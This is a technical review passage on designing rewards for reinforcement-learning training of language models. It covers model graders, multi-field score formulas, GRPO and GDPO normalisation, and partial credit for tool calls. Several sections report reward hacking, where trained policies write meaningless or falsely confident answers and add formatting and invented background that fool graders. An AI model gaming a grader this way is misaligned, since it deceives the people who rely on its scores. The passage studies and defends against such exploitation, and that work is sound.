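### Accurate graders that fail in training

Huang and colleagues tried to improve their hybrid by fine-tuning its small model to check answers, using about 20,000 of the model's own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On correct answers that the rules had rejected, recall rose from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%. They then used the improved model in the hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B.

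After about 450 steps, the reward shot up while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers got worse. The policy had learned to write meaningless text that the fine-tuned model accepted. The same thing happened on two other datasets. The table gives the best result from each run, on six mathematics benchmarks for the first two datasets and on GPQA-Diamond for the third:

| Training data | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid with fine-tuned model |
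|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. The rules offered no protection in any of these runs because the hybrid grader passed the meaningless text to the grading model after the rules had correctly rejected it.

The accuracy test had missed this weakness because it used ordinary attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a range of graders on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answers. Fine-tuning had made their own model easier to fool, raising from 21.7% to 35.0% the share it accepted of answers that merely opened with a claim to be correct. xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of answers of each of six representative kinds. When Huang and colleagues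 trained a policy with xVerify-3B in the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

They suggest that a manipulative answer can steer a grader's written reasoning, which a grader that gives only a verdict doesn't produce. This is plausible, but xVerify was also trained differently from the other graders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They recommend using rules alone where the rules are accurate and a hybrid elsewhere, with a verdict-only model inside the hybrid.

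### Approval for empty answers

Large general-purpose models make the same mistake. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed it when a training run collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens that solved nothing. They tried ten empty answers on a range of graders. On one general-knowledge dataset, the average acceptance rate was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4.

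Huang and colleagues found an average of only 1.2% for the same Qwen model. They used different answers, but the prompt probably also matters. Huang's prompt for general-purpose models left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question greatly reduced the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also trained new graders on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 wrong answers, each the opening sentence of a longer solution. The new graders accepted almost none of the empty answers, including kinds missing from the training data, and their verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched human judgements.

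A grader may have many such flaws, and a policy won't necessarily find the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one it will exploit from a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers sampled per training step, $p$ is the share of them that have a given flaw, and $f$ is the share of those that the grader accepts. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the grader accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A flaw that the grader accepts 90% of the time but that appears in 0.3% of answers is rewarded less than once per step, so training reinforces the more common flaw first.

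Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 36 runs with seven graders. In 12 of these runs, the policy learned to exploit the grader. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. This result helps explain what Huang and colleagues saw with two small models used as graders. When Lyu and colleagues retested those models, the fine-tuned one was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted some empty answers far more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs, but exploited its unmodified base model in only one.

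All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before the experiment. When an empty answer passes on a hard problem, it is often one of the few successes in its group, so it gets a large advantage. On easy problems most answers pass, so the same mistake carries less than half the weight.

The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. The original policy produced the flawed answers 19 times in 174,760 samples, so Lyu and colleagues first added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. Control runs without those examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Some newer graders are also harder to fool. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on at most 1.5% of problems, although Qwen3.6-35B still accepted one kind on 84.7%.

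Screening for empty answers won't catch a policy that writes complete, well-formatted answers that are factually wrong. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a Qwen3-4B model trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as the grader. On 150 questions from a separate test, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and invented background sections. To test whether formatting affected the grade, Su had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

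GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores when it graded the answers five times, so averaging repeated grades would not have helped. Su replaced the long grading prompt, full of examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and didn't see the problem again. The shorter prompt may have helped, but only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong, so the lack of later failures is weak evidence that it did.

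## Combining field scores into one reward

Many tasks call for an answer with several fields, and no single method grades them all well. In the Copernicus task, exact match can check the verdict, but the explanation needs a model grader. The training algorithm still needs one number per answer, so a multi-grader scores each field separately and combines the scores with a formula. The formula determines which mistakes lower the reward most, and it can change which answer gets the highest reward.

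### Sub-graders and a formula

One of OpenAI's examples asks the model for a person's name and email address:

```json
{
  "type": "multi",
  "calculate_output": "(name + email) / 2",
  "graders": {
    "email": {
      "type": "string_check",
      "name": "email_grader",
      "operation": "eq",
      "input": "{{sample.output_json.email}}",
      "reference": "{{item.email}}"
    },
    "name": {
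      "type": "text_similarity",
      "name": "name_grader",
      "evaluation_metric": "fuzzy_match",
      "pass_threshold": 0.9,
      "input": "{{sample.output_json.name}}",
      "reference": "{{item.name}}"
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry under `graders` is an ordinary grader, and its key is a variable in the formula. The service runs both graders on an answer and averages their scores. If the model writes "Jon Doe" for "John Doe", the name scores 0.88 by the edit-distance formula given earlier, so the total is 0.94 when the email is right. An exact email match adds 0.5 to the total, but a single wrong character makes the string check return 0, which limits the total to 0.5.

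Even with the cap, training can reinforce a wrong email. If every answer in a group gets the email wrong, the answer with the best name has the highest score. GRPO then makes that whole answer more likely, including its wrong email.

The formula can use the four arithmetic operations, powers and functions such as `min`, `max`, `floor` and `sqrt`. It has no comparisons or "if" statements, and a multi-grader can't contain another multi-grader, so all the logic has to fit on one line. A designer who needs more can write a Python grader.

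For the Copernicus task, OpenAI uses the formula `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`, where `compliant` is the result of a string check on the verdict. GPT-4o scores the explanation 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, using a prompt that contains the company's policy, the reference explanation and some scored examples.

That prompt leaves out the customer's question and the model's verdict, so GPT-4o can't detect when the explanation contradicts the verdict. For the earlier question about data in transit, the right verdict is "needs review". One of the scored examples gives 0.5 to the claim that Copernicus encrypts data in transit. An answer that combines this claim with the verdict "needs review" contradicts itself but scores 0.75. The verdict "yes" with a perfect explanation scores 0.5, as does the right verdict with a worthless explanation.

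### Sum, product, minimum and gate

A weighted sum is only one way to combine scores. Suppose Copernicus also wants the model to quote the policy passage it relied on, and a third grader scores the quotation. Four possible formulas are:

```
sum:      0.5 * verdict + 0.25 * explanation + 0.25 * quote
product:  verdict * explanation * quote
minimum:  min(verdict, min(explanation, quote))
gate:     verdict * (0.5 + 0.25 * explanation + 0.25 * quote)
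```

A gate is a condition that must hold before any other part of the score counts. Here the condition is a right verdict. The formulas treat the same five answers quite differently:

| Verdict | Explanation | Quote | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
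| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum lets a strong field make up for a weak one, so a wrong verdict with excellent support scores as much as a right verdict with none. The product prevents this, but it also gives low scores to answers that are mediocre in several fields. The minimum is the score of the weakest field. It is the same for the second and third answers, so improving the explanation doesn't raise the reward while the quotation remains just as weak. The gate rejects the wrong verdict but otherwise behaves like the sum.

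A gate can also depend on a graded score. `floor(explanation + 0.25)` equals 1 when the explanation scores at least 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so multiplying the reward by it gives poorly explained answers no reward.

Strict formulas also magnify grading mistakes. If each of the three graders independently scores 10% of correct fields as 0, the product gives no reward to 27% of perfect answers, while the sum lowers their average score by only 10%. The gate gives no reward to 10% of them, all because of the verdict grader, so the best gate is a field that the grader judges reliably. In OpenAI's tool-calling example, a model that writes `1` where the reference has `1.0` loses half the reward under the sum and would lose all of it under a product.

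### Why weights don't settle a field's influence

A field can affect the advantages only if its scores differ within the group, so two fields weighted 0.5 each may not matter equally in training. Suppose the model answers a Copernicus question four times and gets the verdict right every time, while its explanations score 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. OpenAI's formula gives totals of 0.75, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.875. The mean is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is 0.0625, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1.

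A group with equal explanations, two right verdicts and two wrong ones would also have advantages of −1 and +1. Under GRPO, a quarter-point difference in explanation therefore affects the update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict. Lowering the explanation's weight to 0.01 would not change the advantages here, because they depend only on the relative spacing of the scores within the group.

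This can do harm mainly when the explanations don't really differ in quality, because a model grader may give 0.5 to one explanation and 0.75 to another that is just as good. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things equal. The group that differs only in its explanations has one-sixteenth the variance of the group with two wrong verdicts, so the same amount of grading noise does much more damage to it.

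When several fields vary at once, the influence of each depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one field's score and the final advantage. If the fields vary independently, with weights $w_k$ and standard deviations $s_k$, it is

$$\text{correlation of field } k = \frac{w_k s_k}{\sqrt{w_1^2 s_1^2 + w_2^2 s_2^2 + \dots}}$$

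In a group where half the verdicts are right and the explanations again score 0.5 or 0.75, independently of the verdict, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the verdicts and 0.125 for the explanations. With equal weights, the correlation with the combined reward is 0.97 for the verdict and 0.24 for the explanation. The verdict dominates the update while the model still gets some verdicts wrong, but once it gets them all right, the explanation accounts for the whole update. The dominant field can therefore change during a run even if the formula stays the same. *SAW* (2026) reports a training run on tool calls with equal weights in which the correctness score levelled off early while the format score kept changing.

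When Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, a high-variance score dominated the combined reward. The reward was the sum of a translation-quality score and a readability score, and readability varied more throughout the run for which they plotted the spread. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its translation score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model rephrased the text in plain English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With two other base models, GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO-trained models' translations to the original models' output, so a dominant field doesn't always ruin the result.

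Correlations between fields also matter, because the variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of fields. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) give an example with four answers and three rewards, in which the reward with the largest scale accounts for 91.1% of that variance. Fields that move in opposite directions can cancel each other out. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that this can push the denominator towards zero and inflate noise. In the Copernicus task, a right verdict with an explanation worth 0 totals 0.5, and a wrong verdict with an explanation worth 0.75 totals 0.375. If a group contains two of each, the advantages are again +1 and −1, although the totals differ by only 0.125.

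### GDPO: normalising each field separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose to normalise the fields before adding them up. Their method works as follows:

1. For each field, subtract the group's mean score on that field and divide by the group's standard deviation on it.
2. Multiply the results by the fields' weights and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums again across all the prompts in the batch, so that adding more fields doesn't make the updates larger.

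MO-GRPO had already introduced the first step. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without the third.

They illustrate the benefit with two answers and two right-or-wrong fields. Suppose one answer gets neither field right. If the other gets one right, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it gets both right, they are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns −1 and +1 in both cases. Before its last step, GDPO assigns −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, so an answer that gets both fields right gets a stronger push.

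Another of their examples is mistaken. They write that GDPO still produces a signal when three answers all total 1, such as when they score 1, 1, 0 on the first field and 0, 0, 1 on the second. But the second field's advantages are exactly the opposite of the first's, so they cancel.

GDPO only partly fixes the problem with the Copernicus group with four right verdicts. The verdicts contribute nothing, and the explanations contribute −1 and +1, which a weight of 0.5 reduces to −0.5 and +0.5. A group in which the same answers win on both fields would get −1 and +1, so the weight affects how strongly this prompt counts relative to others, which it didn't under GRPO. However, explanations scoring 0.50 and 0.51 would get the same −0.5 and +0.5. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, but it only helps when the scores are even closer than these.

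GDPO also changes the balance within a group. The table shows the group in which verdict and explanation vary independently, with equal weights and before GDPO's last step:

| Verdict | Explanation | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.75 | 0.875 | +1.21 | +1 |
| right | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.73 | 0 |
| wrong | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.73 | 0 |
| wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.21 | −1 |

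Under GDPO, a right verdict with the weaker explanation does no better than a wrong verdict with the stronger one. GRPO gave the verdict more influence because verdict scores differ by a whole point and these explanation scores by only a quarter. GDPO removes that difference in scale, so equal weights give the two fields equal influence. A designer who cares more about the verdict has to give it more weight. With weights of 0.8 for the verdict and 0.2 for the explanation, the four advantages become +1, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.

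In experiments, GDPO's gains have been modest and uneven. Liu and colleagues trained models to call tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting.

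They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. The smaller model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced a correctly formatted output. One likely reason is that differences in the format reward were small compared with differences in the correctness reward, so they had little effect without the division. Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate minor differences between explanations, but it can also help a model learn a field whose reward has a small scale.

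Hu and colleagues compared the methods on programming, with seven reward components. Average scores across four benchmarks for GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, had the highest average at every size. It divides the differences between totals by a number that depends only on how the fields correlate, so a small difference in explanation leads to a small update. By their formula, the Copernicus group with four right verdicts would get advantages of about −0.06 and +0.06, and the best answer in the table above would get +0.22.

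All these methods still compute one advantage for the whole answer. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticises GDPO for this, arguing that it remains a form of reward weighting in which conflicting goals can interfere. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each part of the text its own advantage. In the Copernicus task, the verdict and explanation scores would each affect only the tokens in their own part of the answer.

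This makes explanations hard to compare, because each one depends on the verdict before it. Pavlenko and colleagues trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then state their confidence in the solution. They compared each confidence statement only with others that followed the same kind of solution, correct or incorrect. The method performed about as well as a carefully designed single reward. It suits answers with clearly separate parts, but a reasoning model also writes a long chain of thought before the first field, and that text contributes to every field.

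A designer can check whether one field dominates the reward without changing the algorithm. Hugging Face's documentation for *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source training tool, describes logs of each reward function's mean and standard deviation. Multiplying each standard deviation by the reward's weight gives a rough idea of which reward influences training most. The standard deviation within each prompt's group is a better measure than one taken over many prompts, which also reflects differences in difficulty between prompts.

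### When a gate works better than a weight

Weights can also fail when one field is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a wrong answer within the limit earned as much as a correct one over it. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all the length points within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped at first.

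Reducing the weight on length, the obvious remedy, had a clear effect on a 7-billion-parameter model only at a weight of 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length score varies, so the division cancels out its weight.

Liu and colleagues then gated the length point, awarding it only to correct answers. A wrong answer now earned 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. On AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

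| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy under both algorithms but led to more long answers, and only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model. On MATH, which is easier, the gate did not improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that changing the length weight had a steadier effect once they added the gate. As they lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose consistently.

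### Partial credit for a record that is never correct

So far, the correct answer has always earned the highest score. When the model is uncertain, though, giving credit for separate fields can make a different answer the best choice. Suppose the model has to read a drug and a dose from a barely legible prescription. Among prescriptions that look like this one, the true record is (A, X) in 40% of cases, (B, Y) in 30% and (B, Z) in 30%. The table gives the average score of four possible answers under exact match, under half a point per correct field, and under the same half points with a gate that requires the right drug:

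| Answer | Exact match | Half a point per field | Gate on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, X) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (B, Y) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (B, Z) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (B, X) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Under exact match, the highest-scoring answer is (A, X), the most common record. With equal credit for each field, it is (B, X), which combines the most common drug with the most common dose. (B, X) always earns 0.5 because exactly one field is right. A model that learned to maximise this score would therefore report (B, X), even though no doctor prescribed drug B at dose X.

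Changing the weights doesn't help. If the drug has weight $w$ and the dose $1 - w$, (B, X) averages $0.4 + 0.2w$, more than any other answer for every $w$ between 0 and 1. The gate rules out (B, X), but it gives (B, Y) and (B, Z) a higher average reward than the most common record.

Research on multi-label classification, where a program assigns several labels to each item, describes the same conflict. *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* (Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2010) compares two ways to count errors. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, so minimising it is the same as maximising equal credit per field. The best prediction under this loss takes the most probable value of each label separately and can ignore which values occur together. Subset zero-one loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise, like exact match on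 the whole record. The best prediction under this loss is the most probable complete combination.

Dembczyński and colleagues note that the two predictions coincide when the labels are independent given the input, or when one combination has a probability of at least 0.5. Partial credit can therefore change the best answer only when the model is unsure of the whole record and the fields depend on each other. With only two yes/no fields, choosing the more likely value of each can't produce an impossible record, because two values that each have a probability above 0.5 must sometimes occur together.

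The two measures can also rank trained models differently. In Hu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO did better than CorrGRPO on function names (97.7% against 95.1%) and slightly better on parameter names. But CorrGRPO got more parameter values right and more calls fully correct (67.6% against 63.4%).

The right measure depends on how people will use the output. Credit per field makes sense if each field is useful alone, for example when a hospital counts how often doctors prescribe each drug. But a pharmacist filling a prescription needs the whole record to be right.

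A designer can also combine the two. Hüllermeier et al. (2022), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, describe a family of measures with Hamming loss and subset loss at its extremes. A multi-grader can do something similar by reserving a share $b$ of the reward for complete records:

$$\text{score} = (1 - b) \times \frac{\text{drug} + \text{dose}}{2} + b \times \text{drug} \times \text{dose}$$

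In the prescription example, (B, X) is the best answer until $b$ exceeds 1/7. Between 1/7 and 1/3, (B, Y) and (B, Z) score highest. Above 1/3, the most common record, (A, X), scores highest. These thresholds depend on the probabilities in the example, so a designer would need to estimate new thresholds for another task.

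## All-or-nothing or partial credit: what training experiments found

OpenAI advises developers to use a smooth score instead of pass or fail, because a score that rises gradually as answers improve shows the training algorithm which changes help. In some experiments, though, models trained with partial credit did worse than models whose answers were graded only as right or wrong, possibly because the partial-credit models stopped improving once they had learned the easy part of the task.

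Suppose a model trained with GRPO solves a prompt 10% of the time, and the trainer samples four answers per group. All four fail in about 66% of groups, and all-or-nothing scoring then produces no update because the scores are equal. Partial credit can give the four failures different scores, so the model still learns something from them.

But ranking failures this way may reinforce the wrong behavior. In a group of eight failures, for example, two answers might choose the right function with wrong arguments and score 0.4, while the other six choose the wrong function and score 0.2. GRPO would reinforce the two better failures, including their wrong arguments, as strongly as two perfect answers in a group where the other six scored 0.

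Most of the direct evidence comes from tool calling, where a model responds to a request by calling a function in another program. A call has a function name, parameter names and parameter values, so a grader can give credit for each.

### One call under five scoring rules

Suppose a user asks for a three-day forecast for Paris, and the reference call is `get_forecast(city="Paris", days=3)`. Together, four studies used five rules that could score the model's answer.

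Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, use an all-or-nothing rule. An answer earns 1 if it has the required layout, with reasoning first and then the tool call, and if the function and every argument match the reference. The order of the arguments doesn't matter. For comparison, they tried a rule that gives a wrong call 0.2 for the layout and another 0.2 for the right function name.

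Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add up credit for every part of the call. For a single call with $k$ parameters, their correctness score is

$$6 \times \frac{\text{name} + \text{parameters} + \text{values}}{2 + k} - 3$$

Here "name" is 1 for the right function and 0 otherwise. "Parameters" is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the two sets of parameter names, and "values" is the number of correct values. The result ranges from −3 to 3, and a correct layout earns a separate point.

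*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for arguments only when the function name is right. The right function earns 0.4, the right set of parameter names adds 0.3, and getting all the values right as well adds another 0.3. The layout has a small separate effect.

The grader in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) also credits arguments only if the function is right, but it scores each argument separately. It gives 0.2 for a readable call, 0.3 for the right function, and up to 0.5 for the arguments, in proportion to how many are right.

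The table scores five answers that all have the right layout. The additive and gated columns leave out the separate layout points.

| Answer | All-or-nothing | Layout and name | Additive | Gated | Gated, per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Right function, one value wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Right function, both values wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
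| Wrong function, right arguments | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong function, unrelated arguments | 0 | 0.2 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under the additive rule, calling the wrong function with the right arguments loses no more credit than getting one value wrong. The function name matters even less on calls with more parameters, since it contributes only one part in $2 + k$ of the score.

### Conflicting results on tool calls

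Qian and colleagues found that finer credit worked better. They trained three small models on 4,000 examples from three public datasets, with four answers per prompt, and made the correctness score coarser in steps. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling:

| Credit for correctness | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
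|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, as above | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| No credit for partly matching sets of names | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Arguments all-or-nothing | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Whole call all-or-nothing | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

All four versions kept the separate point for layout, so even the last is not purely binary.

The result for the smallest model is less convincing than it looks. Most of its decline came from requests that none of the available tools could satisfy, where the model should make no call. It handled 56% of these correctly with additive credit and 12% with all-or-nothing credit. But Qian and colleagues tried eight changes to the reward on this model, including some unrelated to partial credit, and seven of them lowered this figure to about 25% or less. Almost any change to the reward seems to have damaged this skill. On BFCL's curated function calls, the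 model scored 78.0% with additive credit and 76.4% with all-or-nothing credit.

The Llama results are better evidence. The model scored 74.4% on curated calls with additive credit and 52.0% with all-or-nothing credit, while its handling of unsuitable requests barely changed.

Qian and colleagues also report that the correctness reward rose less during training when the credit was coarser. This is weak evidence of slower learning, because the coarser rules were also stricter and would give the same answers lower scores.

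Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a pool of nearly 70,000 training examples. They tested it on BFCL's synthetic calls and on its "live" calls, which come from real use:

| Reward | Synthetic | Live |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 89.25% | 80.38% |
| Partial credit for layout | 87.83% | 79.64% |
| Partial credit for layout and function name | 88.54% | 76.61% |
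| All-or-nothing, no layout requirement | 87.63% | 76.24% |

Partial credit for layout made little difference on live calls, and adding credit for the function name lowered the score by another three points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Reward hacking should make calls with the right function and wrong arguments more common during training, and they don't report a count of those calls. On synthetic calls, adding credit for the function name raised the score slightly.

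Dropping the layout requirement from the all-or-nothing reward hurt performance on live calls about as much as using the worse of the two partial-credit schemes. The requirement makes the model write out its reasoning before the call, so it may do more than keep the output tidy.

Liu, Yin and colleagues compared three rewards under otherwise identical conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Zhang and colleagues used, on the 4,000 examples from *ToolRL*. The trainer used every prompt in half of the runs, and in the rest it selected prompts whose difficulty was close to the current average, plus some of the hardest. API-Bank is another tool-calling test.

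| Reward | API-Bank, all prompts | API-Bank, selected | BFCL, all prompts | BFCL, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Additive | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The order is the same in all four columns. With every prompt in use, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored slightly lower on API-Bank than the 62.5% it scored before training.

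Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. When Liu, Yin and colleagues changed the weights of the gated reward from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the API-Bank score dropped from 72.2% to 69.5%. Such a slight change shouldn't matter much, so differences of two or three points between runs may be due to chance. With all prompts used, the gated reward's lead over the additive one is about that size. The additive reward's lead over all-or-nothing is a little larger, at 3.8 points on both tests.

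The two rewards also differ in more than the gate. Unlike the additive reward, the gated reward gives no credit for getting one value right out of several. The gated reward's better results therefore can't come from finer credit for arguments, but they may come from the gate, the smaller role of layout or both.

Laskar and colleagues studied six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets. Their code includes an option for an all-or-nothing reward, but the paper reports results only for partial credit, so it doesn't show which works better. The results do show that partial credit can improve strict accuracy. When tested on the dataset they had trained on, the models got more calls exactly right than before training in 17 of 18 cases. Supervised fine-tuning was still the best method in 15 of the 18.

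### Near misses in other tasks

In tool calling, partial credit usually means counting correct parts. A grader can also measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, did this for tasks such as counting the letters in a word or writing a sentence of a set length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with all-or-nothing rewards and once with finer ones. The finer rewards included:

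$$\text{counting: } \frac{1}{1 + (\text{error})^2} \qquad\qquad \text{length: } 1 - \frac{|\text{actual} - \text{target}|}{\text{target}}$$

A count off by one earns 0.5, and a count off by two earns 0.2. A 45-word sentence earns 0.9 when the target is 50 words. The length score cannot go below zero.

The model's average accuracy was 11.7% before training, 16.1% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 20.4% with the finer one. The test accepted only exact answers, so the higher scores reflect more correct answers rather than closer wrong ones. Nearly all the extra gain came from five tasks that treat words or characters as whole units, including counting them and writing to a set length. Accuracy on those tasks was 17.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and 25.1% with the finer one. On five tasks about the internal structure of words and characters, it was 14.8% and 15.7% respectively,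 though the finer reward still graded three of those five as simply right or wrong.

The model didn't improve on one task, which was to shuffle a list of words so that no word stayed next to an original neighbor. It succeeded 0.17% of the time both before and after training with the finer reward, which gave credit for each pair of neighbors that the model separated.

The formula may be one reason. A random shuffle of 50 words leaves about two of the 49 original pairs together on average, so it already scores about 0.96, only 0.04 below a perfect answer. The score also drops to zero if the model loses or adds a word, which is easy to do in a long list. Zhao, Wang and colleagues don't report which problem was more common.

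Medical answers have a different problem, because a good answer must meet many criteria. Suppose an answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria. Only 1.8% of answers would meet them all, and about 90% of groups of six answers would contain no perfect answer.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) argue against binary rewards in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. They trained a Qwen3-14B model to answer questions about heart problems, while a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers against each rubric criterion separately. Their hybrid reward gives up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria met, subtracts up to 4.5 for undesirable content and adds 5 for a flawless answer. Their complexity-aware reward is larger for questions with more criteria.

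They compared these with two earlier ways of scoring the same criteria, on 500 questions from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights for each type of criterion | 39.6% |
| One overall rating | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity-aware | 50.2% |

All four rewards give partial credit, so the table doesn't show how an all-or-nothing reward would have performed. It does show that the details of a partial-credit reward can matter a great deal. The fixed-weight sum and the hybrid reward both add up separate judgements on the same criteria, yet their results differ by ten points.

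Ahmadi and colleagues' explanation for the difference is partly wrong. They write that the bonus for questions with many criteria produces larger updates on those questions. But the bonus multiplies the reward of every answer to a question by the same number, and GRPO cancels that number exactly when it divides by the standard deviation. The hybrid reward has no such bonus and its result was close, which fits this. The two remaining explanations are the different weights and the different treatment of undesirable content, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

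GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model tends to score highly. A clinician rated 34 of 56 answers from the complexity-aware model as acceptable, but didn't review the untrained model's answers for comparison.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The best-supported explanation is that the studies gave partial credit for different things. Zhang and colleagues gave it for layout and the function name but not for arguments, while Qian and colleagues gave most of it for arguments.

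Results from Liu, Yin and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one run with selected prompts, they gave credit only for the function name, and the model scored 64.2% on API-Bank, about the same as with the all-or-nothing reward. Adding credit for parameter names raised the score to 69.5%, and adding credit for values raised it to 72.2%. The name-only reward differs somewhat from the scheme that failed for Zhang and colleagues, which still gave a fully correct call more credit than a correct name alone.

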